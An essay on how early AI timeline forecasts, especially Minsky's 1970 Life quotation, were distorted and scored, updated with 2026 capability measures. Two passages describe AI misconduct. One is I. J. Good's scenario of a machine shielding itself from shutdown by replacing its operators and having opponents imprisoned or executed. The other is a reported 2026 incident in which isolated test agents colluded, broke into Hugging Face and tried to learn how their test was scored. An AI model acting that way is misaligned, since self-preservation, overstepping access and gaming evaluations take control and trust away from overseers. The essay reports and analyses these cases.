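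Experts have also underestimated AI progress. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, most were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls people who staked their careers on AI becoming hugely important. He thought this was a bad career choice, but it worked out better than he could have imagined. But a list of early believers who were right is as selective as an archive of failed forecasts, and Matthews doesn't claim that they were right about the dangers.

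In January 2026, Horgan republished his profile of Minsky because the fuss over AI kept reminding him of Minsky. In the profile, which describes Minsky in 1993, Minsky blamed the field's troubles on "physics envy", the wish to reduce the brain to simple formulas. He expected that a machine built on the right theory would start as a baby and learn by watching movies and playing. Horgan did not use Minsky's earlier timetable or his remark about machines keeping humans as pets.

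### How the quotation changed

In *Life*, Minsky says that if computers got control, people would survive at their sufferance and, with luck, as pets. In the second of the BBC's *Reith Lectures 1984*, the philosopher John Searle quoted him as saying that the next generation of computers would be so intelligent that we would be lucky if they kept us around the house as pets. Searle's version omits the condition about control and presents a joke about what might follow a disaster as a forecast about the next computers.

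American Heritage changed it further by attaching the line "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets" to Minsky's genuine 1967 textbook forecast. In the textbook passage, as Muehlhauser prints it, Minsky writes that "few compartments of intellect" will remain outside the machine's realm and does not mention pets.

No earlier source for this version of the line is known. Most likely somebody combined the textbook's forecast with a misremembered version of the joke that appeared in *Life* three years later. The ten years could be a rounding of "three to eight" or come from Simon's ten-year predictions. Searle's version may have a similar origin, with Minsky's "within a generation" turned into the next generation of computers, but this is a guess.

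The quotation site Quotewise keeps Minsky's original wording but joins his remarks about the timetable, the loss of control, humans becoming pets and his warnings to the Pentagon into one speech, separated only by ellipses. A reader would think that Minsky expected computers to take control a few months after reaching genius level. In the magazine, these remarks are pages apart, and the loss of control depends on people first putting a computer in charge of the economy or the nuclear defenses.

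Even Muehlhauser, who did more than anyone to check the quotation, makes a small, harmless error, writing that the machine will "be able to educate itself" where Darrach wrote "begin to educate itself". Shortened versions do more harm. Skeptics usually quote the date and leave out the argument about control, so their readers never learn that there was an argument to assess.

### Ninety-five forecasts

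Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to judge the whole record of AI predictions instead of a few famous cases. They used a database of 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from publications going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities.

Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "three to eight years" from 1970 becomes 1975. If they gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year. This makes forecasts easy to compare but hides how unsure the forecasters were. McCarthy's "five to 500 years", for example, would become 252 years.

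They then tested two popular theories about such forecasts:

1. *People predict AI just in time to save themselves from death.* The data did not support this. Of 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.
2. *AI is always about 20 years away.* The data gave this some support. Of 62 forecasts they counted as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, and so did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert.

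The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the old ones.

The comparison with failed forecasts is weaker than it looks, because a forecast can fail only once its date has passed. The forecasts that had failed by 2012 were therefore bound to include few long ones. For example, a 1970 prediction that AI would take 50 years could not have failed by then. The *Life* timetable also doesn't fit the supposed habit of predicting that AI is 20 years away, although the "15 years" that Darrach heard from other researchers comes close.

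*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake, and they agreed. The public spreadsheet had no column for experts. They had apparently misread a column recording whether a forecast rested on "expert authority" or on a model or some other method. Moravec and Good each appeared as both experts and non-experts, and Darrach, a journalist, counted as an expert.

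Armstrong made a new count, which AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* published with the correction. It separates people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the broad abilities of a person, from other AI researchers:

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
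| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the people trying to build such a machine were clearly the most optimistic group, perhaps because people who think a goal is hopeless seldom choose to work on it. If so, the famous forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s would have been too early even if each forecaster had given his honest opinion.

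The paper's general argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. People become good at forecasting when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also argue that people can predict progress fairly well when it needs only steady work, but not when it needs a new idea. Many forecasts assume that AI will arrive when computers reach some measure of the brain's power, without showing that no new ideas are needed. McCarthy made much the same objection to Moravec in 1976.

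Armstrong and Sotala cited Darrach's article as an example of people saying AI was just around the corner. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined several famous cases in detail, but not Darrach's article. It covered the Dartmouth proposal, two philosophical criticisms, Kurzweil's forecasts and a paper on the motives that AI systems might develop.

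### Muehlhauser's review

Muehlhauser checked the original texts in 2016 and found that the hype was real, peaking between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerated it. One of his examples is Simon's statement, which he dates to 1960, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He also quotes the passage that follows, in which Simon expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as handling rough terrain or dealing with customers face to face.

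Simon didn't expect machines to displace people from work altogether, but that doesn't make his forecast of their abilities much more modest. People can keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them.

Muehlhauser's other main example is Darrach's article in *Life*. Bertram Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, told McCorduck that Darrach never saw a demonstration because the team was changing computer systems throughout his visit. Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. The ramp task was real, but by Raphael's account Darrach did not watch it. Minsky called his own quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. These accounts make the timetable harder to believe, though Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the long rebuttal that Minsky wrote at the time.

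Muehlhauser also found that the collection of forecasts was less varied than its size suggests. It contains fewer independent opinions than forecasts, because many of the forecasters talked to one another or answered the same interviewer. Of 65 forecasts by individuals, five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

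He thought he might well have believed Simon and Minsky if he had spent less than 15 hours studying the field in the 1960s, but would probably have sided with skeptics such as Shannon if he had spent more than 40. He was especially impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 criticisms of AI's methods he judged largely correct. Dreyfus could not yet point to decades of missed deadlines, so he had to argue from what the programs did, which is harder than quoting old dates but more useful.

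Old forecasts are also difficult to score fairly as a group. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many were too vague to judge, and that even precise ones could be hard to check. Minsky's forecast is popular with skeptics partly because it gives a specific date rather than an open-ended phrase like "a visible future".

### The timeline of early warnings

The *Life* interview is missing from the best-known list of early warnings about AI, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The timeline runs from Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993 and records when each important idea first appeared. Its entry for 1970 is a paper by Good, who wanted an association to study the effects of an ultraintelligent machine and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

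Good also explained how a machine that could only give advice might protect its power supply:

1. It recommends who should operate it, and suggests paying them well.
2. It chooses older men, who won't worry about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces them with robots, so that nobody can switch it off.
4. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

The machine Minsky described in *Life* is safe from being switched off because a country depends on it. Good's machine actively protects itself from being switched off, and each of the early steps would look reasonable to the people who took it. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

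The other part of Minsky's argument, rivalry with the Russians, was not new either. The timeline quotes a 1966 book by Cade, who argued that any major nation led by a superior machine would soon dominate the rest, so the others would have to hand control to their own machines or submit. Since the timeline lists only new ideas, Muehlhauser had good reason to leave *Life* out.

He does cite Minsky's 1984 afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*, which warned that a slight accident of careless design could lead very powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours. This signed text is much better evidence that Minsky worried about control than *Life* is.

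One reader complained that the timeline was cherry-picked because it left out the skeptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticized these ideas before 1993. About half of those who replied to Michie's question in 1972 called the risk of a takeover negligible, which partly answers him, though Michie didn't report their reasons.

Summaries of the timeline can mislead. A LessWrong article based on it says that nobody stated the risks explicitly until Good did in 1970, but the timeline includes a 1959 quotation from Good about the possible "extermination of the human race". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a 2023 history of the subject, calls most thought about it before 2000 "extremely speculative", which is a fair description of both the warnings and the reassurances.

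### The dates in late 2026

By October 2026, almost 48 years had passed since the last date in the *Life* forecast. Minsky's better-documented forecasts were also too early. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and he died in 2016. He later said in PBS's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* that at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 he and his colleagues had expected to need 30 or 40 years, or until 1986 to 1996.

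Experts disagree about whether any machine yet has the general intelligence of an average person. Current systems can discuss Shakespeare and tell a joke. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The figure was three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and 16 hours is the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably. These tasks are done at a computer, so they don't show whether a machine can do physical work such as greasing a car.

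In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. It scored 99.9 percent with software features that OpenAI had designed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) and said it was not claiming that the system was AGI.

Moravec's dates of 1986 and 2010 also failed, but his forecast of 2040 is still open and no longer looks extreme. Forecasters on Metaculus (July 2026) expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median forecast of 2050 from its expert panel, assuming AGI arrives this century. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a machine to beat the 90th-percentile professional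 in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Moravec did better on hardware. In 1998 he expected cheap machines to reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, in the 2020s. A graphics card that Nvidia released in 2022 for $1,599 is rated at about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which is close, though an arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as an instruction. The card doesn't by itself provide human-level intelligence, so McCarthy was right that hardware alone would not be enough.

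But he and Minsky were too hopeful about small computers. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a smartphone of 2015 was 2.9 million times as fast. Researchers have since made their greatest progress with programs that learn from huge amounts of data on very large computers, which supports Moravec's view that the machines of the 1970s were far too slow.

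### Self-improvement and control in late 2026

In the *Life* forecast, a machine of average intelligence would educate itself to genius level in a few months. Nothing like that has happened. AI systems have improved very quickly since 2023, but through the work of large companies with thousands of employees.

Machines are doing more of the work, as the men at Project MAC expected. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI systems two unpublished research questions. The systems did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally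 worked on the questions rejected both results.

So Good's loop exists in part, with people still involved. It is uncertain whether the loop will speed up once people are no longer involved, or whether each improvement will be harder to find than the last.

People have already briefly lost control of AI systems. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 copies that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

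The attack ended on July 13, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own systems were probably responsible. This delay is closer to Wiener's warning that people might not know in time to switch a machine off than to Minsky's warning that they might not dare. OpenAI was willing to intervene, and it moved to contain the systems and later paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause delayed its work but did not leave a country without food or defense.

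### What a failed date can show

The chance that people lose control of machines by a given year is roughly the chance that sufficiently capable machines exist by then, multiplied by the chance that people lose control of them if they exist. If the chance of losing control of such machines is 20 percent, the overall risk is 2 percent when there is a 10 percent chance that they exist by that year, and 18 percent when there is a 90 percent chance.

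The failure of the "three to eight years" prediction shows that the predicted machine was very unlikely to arrive by 1978, but it is almost no evidence about whether people could control such a machine. Minsky's argument about the off switch doesn't depend on when the machine arrives, so a skeptic has to answer it on its merits.

A record of bad forecasts matters when someone asks to be believed on authority. If Minsky had said only that he expected people to lose control, his mistakes about dates would be a reason to discount his opinion. But he explained why he expected it, and readers can check his reasons without trusting him.

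The progress of the 2020s makes highly capable machines more likely, so whether they will do as they are told matters more than it did in 1970. It doesn't prove the warnings right, because it is equally consistent with machines that obey and machines that don't. Fredkin's claim that machines will have goals of their own needs separate evidence, such as how systems behave when their instructions conflict or when someone tries to shut them down. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence of that kind, since the systems did things nobody had asked for, but they weren't cleverer than their owners in general, and their owners could stop them.

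Counting the predicted catastrophes that never came can't settle whether AI could cause human extinction, because if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to count it. Lesser losses of control leave a record that researchers can learn from.
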